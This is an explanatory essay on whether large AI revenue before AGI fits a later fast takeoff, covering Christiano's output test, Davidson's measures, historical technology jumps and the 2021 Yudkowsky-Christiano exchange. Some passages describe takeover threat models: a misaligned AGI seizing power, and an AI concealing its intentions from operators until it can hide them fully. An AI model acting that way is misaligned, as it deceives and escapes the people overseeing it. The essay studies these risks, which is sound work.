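# Whether large AI revenue before AGI is compatible with a later fast takeoff

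## The two views of takeoff and why revenue bears on them

In discussions of AI's future, takeoff is the transition from AI with limited impact to AI that transforms or overpowers the world. People who study it have disagreed since at least 2008 about how sudden it will be. Gradualists expect slightly weaker AI to come first and have almost as large an impact. Discontinuists expect a sharp jump in capability, with no sign of it in the impact of earlier systems.

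By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of general-purpose AI, had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026), and explosive economic growth had not begun. Gradualists count this revenue in their favour because they predicted that AI would become very valuable before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Discontinuists reply that weak AI can earn a great deal and that a sudden jump in capability can still follow.

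Much of the dispute concerns the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Writers differ on what counts as cognitive work. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, an economic study, includes any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. Under this definition, much of a plumber's work is cognitive, including looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding each movement of the hands.

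Christiano (2018) made the gradualist case in *Takeoff speeds*, reasoning that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. He argued that this system would already change economic growth and military power almost as much as the full one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a discontinuous takeoff, rejects the last step. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives Yudkowsky's comparison with the atomic bomb: a country either has one or does not, and no slightly worse bomb comes first as a warning.

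### The output test

Checking whether a takeoff is sudden requires a measure of speed. According to the research group AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Under a test Christiano proposed, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The test does not apply if output never doubles within a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Alexander notes that doubling currently takes about 25 years.

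In a simple model, AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year. Each year, AI output triples in one case and grows tenfold in the other.

| Year | Human output | AI output, tripling | World output | AI output, tenfold growth | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | 0.001 | 100 |
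| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 0.01 | 103 |
| 2 | 106 | 12.6 | 119 | 0.14 | 106 |
| 3 | 109 | 37.8 | 147 | 1.4 | 111 |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 14 | 127 |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 140 | 256 |

With tripling, the takeoff is slow because world output more than doubles over the first four years and only then doubles within a single year. With tenfold growth, the takeoff is fast because output rises by about a quarter in the four years before it doubles in one. In this model, the border between slow and fast takeoff is a little above threefold growth.

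The tripling case, from the LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how misleading the word "slow" can be. The economy grows by about 6 percent between year 0 and year 1, which is high but has precedents. Four years later it doubles in twelve months. Hardly anyone living through that would find it slow, and by Bostrom's timescales it would probably rank as moderate.

The test concerns the order of two events, not their dates, so a slow takeoff could start next year and a fast one in 2070. A slow takeoff would give people time to study weaker systems and involve governments, but it would not necessarily be safe. Alexander relays the objection that it may be more frightening than a fast one, because plans go stale as the situation keeps changing and relatively unintelligent systems might do catastrophic harm before any superintelligence exists.

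The test is also coarse. Davidson derives a finer measure from Christiano's proposal, the ratio of each doubling time to the next, and calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Christiano's test would class this sequence as slow despite the ratio of 4, because the two-year doubling fits inside a four-year period that ends before the one-year doubling starts. None of the five doublings of world output between 1913 and 2019 had a ratio as high as 2. Davidson guesses that the transition will include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a better than one-in-five chance of a ratio above 8.

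### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

World output measures the economy, but many of the discontinuists' claims are about what AI can do. Davidson therefore separates capability takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities grow as they approach and pass those of people, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI's effects on the economy grow. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures capability takeoff by the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. One of Davidson's measures of impact takeoff is the time it takes annual economic growth to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent.

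Either capability takeoff or impact takeoff can be the faster of the two. AI capabilities might rise quickly while regulation, safety concerns and equipment shortages hold back their use. If those obstacles ease only over decades, a fast capability takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. Physical limits alone could slow the impact considerably. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold as long as the stock of machinery and the level of technology stay fixed. Impact can also grow faster than capability if firms adopt more advanced AI with shorter delays. In Davidson's extreme version of this case, regulators keep AI out of the economy almost entirely, so economic statistics show almost no effect until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with people's, seizes power by force.

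Revenue measures AI's impact. Drawing conclusions about capability from it requires assuming that what AI can do shows up fairly soon in what people pay for it. Gradualists tend to accept that assumption and discontinuists tend to doubt it, and much of the argument over AI revenue is about whether it holds.

### Why revenue, and what it measures

AI revenue replaced world output as the test because it changes much earlier. Christiano pointed out in 2023 that on both views, AI has a large effect on total output only fairly close to the point where growth turns explosive. The output test therefore resolves too late to be of much use. A hundredfold rise in AI sales, from $1 billion to $100 billion a year, is easy to see in the accounts of a few companies, but it amounts to about a thousandth of the world economy, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth statistics.

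Revenue also bears on the output test later on. You and Bye calculate that if AI sales tripled every year, they would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they warn that this calculation is very naive. Either the growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the economy, and outsiders can track which is happening quarter by quarter.

Most published numbers are run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's formula, which Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got from an unnamed source and Willison (2026) quoted, multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13 and adds twelve times the monthly subscription income. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put the result at about $81 billion on that date. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on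 $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported booked revenue of $17.0 billion for the whole third quarter, which would come to $68 billion over four such quarters. The two figures are compatible because, when sales are climbing, the latest month exceeds the average of the quarter before it. Treating a run rate as a year's revenue assumes that customers will keep buying at the latest pace.

Accounting conventions also affect the revenue figure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, noted that Anthropic books sales through cloud marketplaces gross, counting the customer's entire payment as revenue. According to You and Bye, OpenAI books only the share that the cloud provider passes on. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20 (the split is invented for illustration), the first convention yields $100 of revenue and the second $80 for the same work. The combined total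 of $105 billion mixes the two conventions. Totals for the whole industry may also count some revenue twice, since a firm that sells a coding tool may pay much of its revenue to the lab whose model the tool runs on.

These distortions are small compared with a dispute that spans several orders of magnitude. The value that revenue leaves out may matter more. Buyers generally pay less than a service is worth to them, which is one reason AI's effect on output could exceed the size of its market, a possibility Davidson allows for. Revenue also leaves out free use, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, writes that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free.

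Revenue also omits AI that a company uses on its own work. A lab whose models write its code and run its experiments makes no sale by doing so, however valuable the work is. This may be the most serious gap for the question of takeoff, because one route to a sudden jump is AI that improves AI inside a lab.

Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue. Revenue depends heavily on unimportant accounting questions, such as whether a transaction takes place within one firm or between two, whereas chips and electricity cost money whoever uses the result. He thought cost would be the better measure especially if large technology companies reinvest most of what their AI produces and if investors compete to buy computing power. But spending reflects hopes for future AI as well as the usefulness of current AI. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases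 at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and related infrastructure. That is about eleven times the company's run rate, and much of it is a bet on systems that do not yet exist.

### Compatibility and evidence

Discontinuists respond to the sales figures by saying that their view is about AGI and does not predict what weaker systems will earn. Translation, customer support and programming are large markets, and software that could never run a laboratory or redesign itself may still take a big share of them. On this account, AI revenue is evidence that the software is useful but does not make a jump at AGI any less likely.

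Gradualists answer that AI can transform the world suddenly only if earlier AI has not already transformed it. Anyone who predicts a sudden transformation must therefore expect revenue from pre-AGI systems to level off at some point, and each rise in revenue rules out a plateau at any lower level.

The debate involves two questions, and participants sometimes answer one when their opponents have asked the other. The first is whether high revenue is logically compatible with a later jump. It is, as Christiano said in 2023. Systems below the threshold for a jump can still make money, so Anthropic's revenue alone can't refute a fast takeoff. Gradualists forecast revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, far more than today's sales, so the record so far covers only the early part of the path they describe.

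Large revenue before AGI could be compatible with a later jump and still make one less probable. How much less depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the revenue is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that AI sales of $100 billion a year before AGI had a probability of 90 percent if gradualists are right and 60 percent if discontinuists are right. The ratio would be 1.5, and someone who began at 50 percent on each view should move to 60 percent for gradualism and 40 percent for discontinuism. If such sales were equally probable under both views, the ratio would be 1 and the sales would not be evidence for either view, however large they were.

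Alexander compared a forecast of steady growth with a forecast of steady growth that ends suddenly, and remarked that "these worlds look the same until you are dead." If the same is true of AI revenue, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 throughout. That depends on how much revenue each side had reason to expect from weaker AI, and on whether they formed that expectation before the revenue arrived.

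## From 2008 to 2018, a sudden jump against investment that follows value

Both sides set out their expectations when general-purpose AI earned almost nothing. In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript of their 2011 debate in person and a technical report by Yudkowsky.

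Yudkowsky imagined a single project, possibly a small one, building an AI that is better than its makers at designing AI. That AI designs a better successor, which does the same, and within weeks or even hours the latest version is able to take over the world. The project doesn't need to be rich, because once its AI passes that point, the AI does work that would otherwise take an industry of researchers.

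Hanson expected AI to arrive more the way farming and industry did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view this way: many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. A review of the book on the economics site Econlib sided with Hanson, arguing that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, would come gradually and from many places, with no dramatic advantage for whoever moved first.

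Hanson's economy of partial advances implies earnings along the way, since other people have to find each advance worth using before they build on it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't imply this, because it concerns only what happens after one system crosses a threshold. Still, a small project that surprises everyone fits most naturally into a world that AI has barely changed. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano understood his opponents to be picturing a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. This is his interpretation of what they imagined, and it doesn't establish what AI revenue they expected.

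### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), restated the debate as a question about returns. When an AI uses a gain in ability to improve AI, through better algorithms or more and faster hardware, how much further ability does it get? Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would rule it out. The evidence he considered included human evolution, the improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs.

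In the simplest version, each gain produces a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is below 1, a first gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

Christiano objected in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. In a written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In a nuclear reactor, *k* is the number of new fissions that each fission sets off, and output is very different when *k* is 1.001 than when it is 0.999.

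The comparison is right about the end state but leaves out how long it takes to get there. After 100 rounds, gains are about 0.90 times their original size with *k* at 0.999 and 1.11 times with *k* at 1.001, changes that hardly anyone would notice. After 10,000 rounds, they are about 0.00005 times and 22,000 times their original size. Those 10,000 rounds would take a little over a year at an hour each, but more than eight centuries at a month each. So a threshold in *k* produces a sudden takeoff only if rounds are short or if *k* climbs well past 1 soon after reaching it. Yudkowsky expects something like this. Humans went from mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by evolution's standards, and he puts the corresponding interval for AI at a month or possibly an hour.

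The 2013 framework does not determine how much a system below the threshold would earn either. A system that multiplies its makers' improvements tenfold and then stalls could be an excellent product or a useless one, because *k* depends on what the system does for its successor rather than on its usefulness to customers, which drives sales.

### Christiano's mechanism

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*, which he published on his blog *The Sideways View* on 24 February 2018, supplied the missing link between earnings and the size of the next step. He disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, for instance that intelligence is a messy thing with a great many parts, and thought his own case did not need them. It needs people who want to make money. The reasoning is spread over his replies to a series of objections, but as a sequence it runs like this:

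1. A system weaker than AGI is already useful.
2. It earns money, or investors can see that a somewhat better one would.
3. Money and skilled people move into the field.
4. They find and use up the cheap improvements, including ones that a small group might otherwise have combined into a single leap.
5. The next system is therefore only a little better than the last, and the cycle repeats.

Revenue is a sign that weaker systems are useful, and it pays for the search that removes the opportunity for a leap. A large jump needs a neglected field, where one team can suddenly do much more than anyone has tried. Christiano explained AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, in roughly this way. Individual programmers had worked on computer Go until DeepMind put a large team on it, and he expected that a curve relating progress to spending would have predicted most of the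 result. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he said his view predicts that things are easier to improve when people have not yet spent much on them.

Christiano argued that takeoff need not be sudden even though a machine-learning system can go from useless to impressive within days as it trains. He compared such a system with the best one somebody could have trained six months earlier. If a group can raise some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months before, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, because its owner would profit enormously in the meantime.

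In an example with invented figures, the July project costs $8 billion, and the weaker system could have been built in January for $4 billion. Its owner would have had six months before the better one appeared, and would have needed about $670 million a month to recover the money. If the January project had only a one-in-ten chance of working, investors would want about $6.7 billion a month if it succeeded, which is still little for something that transforms the world economy, so somebody should have built it. The same reasoning applies to the January project, which had a $2 billion predecessor the previous July and a $1 billion predecessor the January before that. Far enough back, there is a system that nobody had reason to build because it would have earned less than it cost. The first system anyone builds for profit is only just worth the money, and its successors improve on it by steps.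 Christiano made the same argument about conquest. If an AGI would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to gain a fairly large advantage and used it to take the project away.

But if half the money in January buys a system that is useless, just as half a critical mass of uranium is useless as a bomb, then no one profits in the spring and there is a sudden jump in July. The example shows how profit-seeking would exploit a smooth relation between spending and usefulness, but it gives no reason to believe that the relation is smooth.

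### What the mechanism assumes

The argument requires usefulness to rise smoothly with effort, and most of Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism targets this assumption. He granted that a more primitive version of a world-conquering technology should make somebody rich if three curves have no jumps: effort to technology, technology to thinking ability, and thinking ability to effects on the world. He doubted that all three are smooth, arguing that no company with 95 percent of the ideas behind Amazon has a tenth of its market value, and that no currency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. The third curve can jump even when thinking ability does not, because an AI that can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators has reason to wait and act once it can hide all of it.

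Somebody must also be able to capture the value. In Yudkowsky's examples, the obstacle is getting permission. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little when approval takes nearly all of the remaining time, and an AI that can drive a car may still not be allowed on the road. Where regulation or habit keeps AI out of a market, a useful system may earn little, so investors have less reason to fund it. This obstacle is much lower for a company whose models write software for millions of willing customers.

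Investors also have to respond in time, and in Atlantic telegraphy they did not. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts that the first cable between Europe and North America worked for about a month in 1858, and people celebrated in the streets. The second came eight years later, apparently delayed mostly by a lack of support. Although the value of a cable was obvious, it did not attract many competitors. One businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts to lay one, supplying much of the money himself and founding new companies as the old ones failed.

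Finally, the money has to fund the work that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale, because turning prototypes into products takes time. If the prototype uses the same methods as the products, revenue has still paid for work that used up the easy improvements. If it rests on a different idea, investors may have spent years perfecting the wrong technology, and few people may have worked on the right one, even in a field with large sales.

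Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the mechanism and gave physical reasons for it: nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and the outcome of a war is very sensitive to explosive power. He wrote that he would be pretty persuaded of a jump at AGI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong.

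### How often technologies have jumped

One way to check the mechanism is to count jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. In its worked example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new device reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would normally have taken 100 years but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It called a jump robust if it judged that no plausible continuation of the old trend would have reached the new point.

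They deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. They drew candidates from their own knowledge, searches and the public, and according to Discover magazine they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The final set had 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve, or 32 percent, had a jump that was both large and robust, and these jumps came from ten separate events. Because the group selected for jumps, 32 percent is a loose upper bound on the share of similar technologies with such a jump. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would pass the stricter test, as its author supposes, the share is 8 percent.

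Those figures are per trend, over periods that are sometimes very long. Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history, but they made up 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump.

Christiano's mechanism predicts that jumps should be rarer in well-funded fields. The study does not test this, and Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer when people put more effort, more directly, into the thing being measured. The closest evidence comes from grouping the measures by what they capture, including features and performance. A feature is a good quality that is not the main point of the work, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is close to the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a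 day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 4 |

We would expect this pattern if people steadily improve what they are paid for, while other things improve in irregular jumps. The Paris Gun of the First World War shot a shell 25 miles up when the previous record Grace knows of was about one mile, probably because few people had wanted to shoot that high. There was also little demand for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any before it. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. But six performance trends are very few, and the researchers assigned the categories themselves. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings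 and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress, but two cases are also very few.

Nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first atomic bombs had around 4,500 times its power. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so a huge investment accompanied the jump instead of preventing it. The money arrived all at once, after physicists had understood what was possible, because there was no earlier market in weak atomic bombs to attract it sooner. However, the study found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

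Flight across the Atlantic is the more awkward case for Christiano, because weaker aircraft did have paying customers. Ocean liners held the record for the fastest crossing until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop at about four times the liners' speed. AI Impacts estimates that the speed of carrying a weapon across the ocean jumped 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been improving steadily since 1903, and governments had bought bombers like the one Alcock and Brown modified throughout the war. But no aeroplane could compete for the record until its range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then aeroplanes were much faster than ships. Grace notes that if the Wright brothers' first machine had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Investment in weaker aircraft smoothed the progress of aeroplanes without preventing a sudden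 jump in the speed of crossing the ocean.

If AI follows that case, systems that each do part of a job could earn plenty of revenue before a sudden change, which would come once they can do the whole job without people. The case also suggests where to look for warning, since anyone who plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes, and not just the ocean-crossing record, could have seen the jump coming.

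### Humans and chimpanzees

The most important disputed case comes from biology. Yudkowsky was already using it in 2008, and the reference page *AI Takeoff* cites his post *Hard Takeoff* for the point that a small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees led to a huge increase in capability. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the machinery of a human brain but less than a tenth of human technology. If AI development passes through a chimpanzee-like stage, the last system before AGI will be almost worthless, nobody will make money from it, and Christiano's cycle will not start.

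Christiano regards the gap between humans and chimpanzees as the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still thinks it weak. Evolution selects for the survival and reproduction of individuals, not for a species' scientific ability. It has no foresight, so it would not have made chimpanzees good at research even if that would eventually have benefited them. A process can improve smoothly on the measure it optimises while other measures jump, and scientific ability was one of those other measures. AI developers will optimise for usefulness from the beginning, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be nothing like the animal. He thought it would almost certainly have been enough to gain a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

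He also put a limit on how much the case can prove, which can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Let *p* be the probability that evolution would have produced such a gap even if AI progress is going to be smooth. If AI progress is going to jump, the probability of the gap is at most 1, so the gap is at most 1/*p* times as probable as it is under smooth progress. Starting from even odds, someone who finds Christiano's explanation as likely as not sets *p* at 0.5, gets a ratio of at most 2, and moves to no more than 67 percent for a jump. Someone who sets *p* at 0.1 could move to 91 percent. Yudkowsky's objection concerned the value of *p*. He wrote that theories that explain away the few contrary observations often do not deserve a high prior probability.

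Yudkowsky's main rejoinder in 2021 was that there is at least one place among possible designs for minds where a small change makes a mind far more general, whether or not anyone is optimising for usefulness. Natural selection adds genes, and not too many at a time. It produced chimpanzees by selecting for what chimpanzees do. A modest number of further changes, selected for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other early humans, produced a brain that could also build a nuclear power plant, though no ancestor had ever needed metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that aiming at generality should change the shape of the curve somewhat, but Yudkowsky denies that this makes a smooth curve the natural expectation.

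The rejoinder is a good argument that such a design exists, but it does not show that AI developers will reach it late, after other systems have become capable enough for the last step to be dangerous. Christiano thinks that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first truly general system will be weaker than a human. He questions how long it would stay weak, because a lab that sees an exciting result can give the system a hundred times more computing power, an increase that chimpanzees never had.

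Whether people overlook simple changes with large effects remains in dispute. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides the abilities behind human success into general thinking, social skill and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the first two but very poor at the third. Even parrots, which form words easily, have nothing like an early language. Cultural skills stayed undeveloped because they brought little immediate advantage. Unlike evolution, AI companies can plan ahead, but they too select for what customers will pay for this year, which is narrower than general usefulness. So even a rich industry could neglect an ability that adds little to a coding assistant or a chatbot until it is nearly complete.

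## What each side said in 2021 about earnings before AGI

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued directly about AI revenue before AGI in September 2021. On 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay, and that night the two had the written conversation recorded in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Follow-up conversations with more participants continued until 24 September. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, posted the main transcript on 22 November (MIRI 2021).

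General-purpose AI earned very little in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was just over a year old, and Codex, its model for writing computer code, had only recently come out. Christiano said in a later exchange with Yudkowsky that no deep-learning lab was close to covering its costs. So anything the two men said about AI earnings was a forecast, made without knowing the later sales figures.

### Christiano expected trillions

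Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and about $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Before then, he expected Google to put hundreds of billions of dollars into automating AI research, chipmakers to expand massively, and buyers to bid up the prices of scarce inputs. Investors would pay for most of this in the hope of later profits, but he thought revenues by then would also be "probably in the trillions".

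His mechanism depends on spending at roughly that scale. A team trying to leap ahead would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, and the team would find few cheap improvements left.

Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars in yearly revenue fairly smoothly if technology companies merely redirected their existing research and development spending. Reaching trillions would be harder, but he thought it would not require everybody to use AI. Google alone was already about 1 percent of the US economy, and he pictured Google and its peers growing to 10 or 20 percent.

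The speed of the increase also mattered to Christiano. He conceded that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion in total over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. That year's spending would be ten times everything before it, so most of the search for improvements would happen at once and one group could find several together. If yearly spending instead started at $10 billion and doubled every year, it would reach $1.28 trillion in the eighth year, about as much as in the previous seven years together.

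He made another, less noticed concession. He said a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

### Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep weak AI out

Yudkowsky said that trillions in earnings before AGI sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought weak AI could be useful, but that most of its uses would not be adopted, because in modern economies cleverness is rewarded only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy. He gave the example of e-gold, an early online currency. A version that worked 10 percent better would have earned nothing, he argued, because e-gold was already illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which regulators could not stop before it grew to a trillion dollars.

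He applied the same reasoning to most of the physical economy. He thought aeroplanes and medical technology were expensive mainly because of regulation, and that the law stopped people from building houses however cheaply a machine could do it. He also thought flawless machine translation would not open borders to trade and workers, because language is only one barrier. He therefore expected world output to keep growing at its usual rate until AI killed everyone, without a period of 30 percent growth first.

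Christiano answered that people could still make many things more cheaply and in greater numbers: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments might not let anyone build these things, but he thought it unlikely that every government would refuse.

Yudkowsky's argument was mostly about growth, and he allowed for large sales in lightly regulated markets. He could imagine a future model persuading hundreds of millions of vulnerable people to give away much of their income. AI would then earn trillions, and investors would spend similar amounts on making more seductive AI companions. He said this was not what he mainly expected. But when Christiano asked whether ten more years of important AI without AGI would surprise him, he answered "mildly". He said the world might by then have self-driving cars,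 a much better Codex, and AI companions that were a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the subject of a moral panic.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the regulation argument as a contingent part of the dispute, which seems right. Letting weak AI into the economy would remove Yudkowsky's reason for expecting it to earn little, but not his reasons for expecting a jump.

### The reactor and the prototype at the edge

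One of those reasons was Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, whose output is very different at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and at 1.001. He also cited the history of the first reactor, at the University of Chicago. He said a pile that could almost sustain a reaction existed only an hour before one that could. Earlier nuclear systems had not produced much net power, so anyone who judged the field by the power it could sell would have had no warning.

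Alexander found the comparison between AI and a nuclear reactor confusing. A reactor loses neutrons, but he could see nothing in AI that corresponds to that loss. He reasoned that any AI that can keep improving itself at all is therefore already past the threshold in some sense, and that how long the improvement takes is what matters.

In a conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, framed their disagreement as one about how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. A weak enough system would never get there. Yudkowsky expects the first system that could do it to need a fairly short time. Christiano expects it to need a long time, and expects that time to shrink smoothly for later systems, perhaps by half each year. If the first such system needed 32 years, a system built five years later would need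 only one year. During most of that period, people would improve AI faster than it could improve itself, so its owners would have years to sell it as a tool.

The reactor example gives a reason for a jump. At the end of the September conversation, Yudkowsky addressed where in the industry the jump would occur. He wrote that important technologies often begin as odd prototypes in places where few people have invested. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of all spending on travel machines. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about fifteen people with that much computing power was trying to build a similar system. So he thought there could be a trillion dollars in "what looks like AI R&D" and the decisive system could still be "a weird prototype off to one side".

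The next day he put this more exactly, writing that Christiano's view has to rule out a case in which somebody spends $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. That would require investors to know which path it is, and he thought they seldom know this. He allowed that the path might be an extension of work that had already made people rich or, a little less plausibly, might lie in the middle of a commercial boom. He expected sudden and fatal behaviour even then.

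Christiano doubted that the path to AGI could stay separate from AI products. He thought it unlikely that a technique would help with general problem-solving but not with anything people already do with machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff". He also argued that a system able to improve itself explosively in a day would come years after one able to do it in a month, and that the earlier system would be the one that took off.

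### Products out of nowhere

Christiano argued that if a system that can end the world could appear without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without warning too. AI companies sell many products, he reasoned, so sudden leaps in ability should show up in some of them before a world-ending system appears.

Yudkowsky gave the example of self-driving cars. He said the company that ends the world would be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but the world would end a few years before regulators would normally have approved the car for sale. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably be on the roads long before then, so the company might only have to update them. He concluded that Yudkowsky thought someone might come out of nowhere with a model that could end the world, but did not really expect anyone to do so with one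 that earned a lot of money. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that regulation was not the only reason. He said the system that ended the world would also be the first to cross some threshold, such as a multiplication factor of 1 or what he called the real core of generality.

The car example favours Yudkowsky's argument because governments decide which cars may use the road, while software that helps people write programs needs hardly any approval. Yudkowsky recognised this, and said that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex or AI companions.

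### The Codex test and the growth bet

Codex therefore looked like a fair test. Christiano expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of developing it. He suggested that its revenue might quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from $10 million, that would give $320 million a year after five years and about $10 billion after ten, which is much slower growth than total AI revenue has had since. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

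Yudkowsky offered to consider a bet in which Christiano took the smooth path and he took "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would end up above or below a set number, because big jumps in value would surprise him but failures would not. Yudkowsky then proposed that Christiano should win if income rose along a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky should win if it looked "jumpier", with neither man claiming stagnation as a success. Neither found a way to measure jumpiness, or said who would win if income rose smoothly but much faster than doubling.

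They also doubted that revenue would measure the right thing. Christiano thought the test might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers could be slow to adopt a model whose abilities had jumped. Yudkowsky worried that if several companies sold similar coding models, competition might leave each earning far less than its model was worth to customers, and that improving the models might not narrow the gap much.

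Another difficulty was that each man thought the present fit his own theory. If asked for a near-term forecast, each would extend the existing trend, so they would agree. A week later Christiano offered to bet on the economic value of language models or coding models in two, five or ten years, on the size of almost any industry, or on any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know numbers." In an exchange that Alexander quotes, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky mostly had no views about what AI would do, measured by the jobs it did or the money people paid for it.

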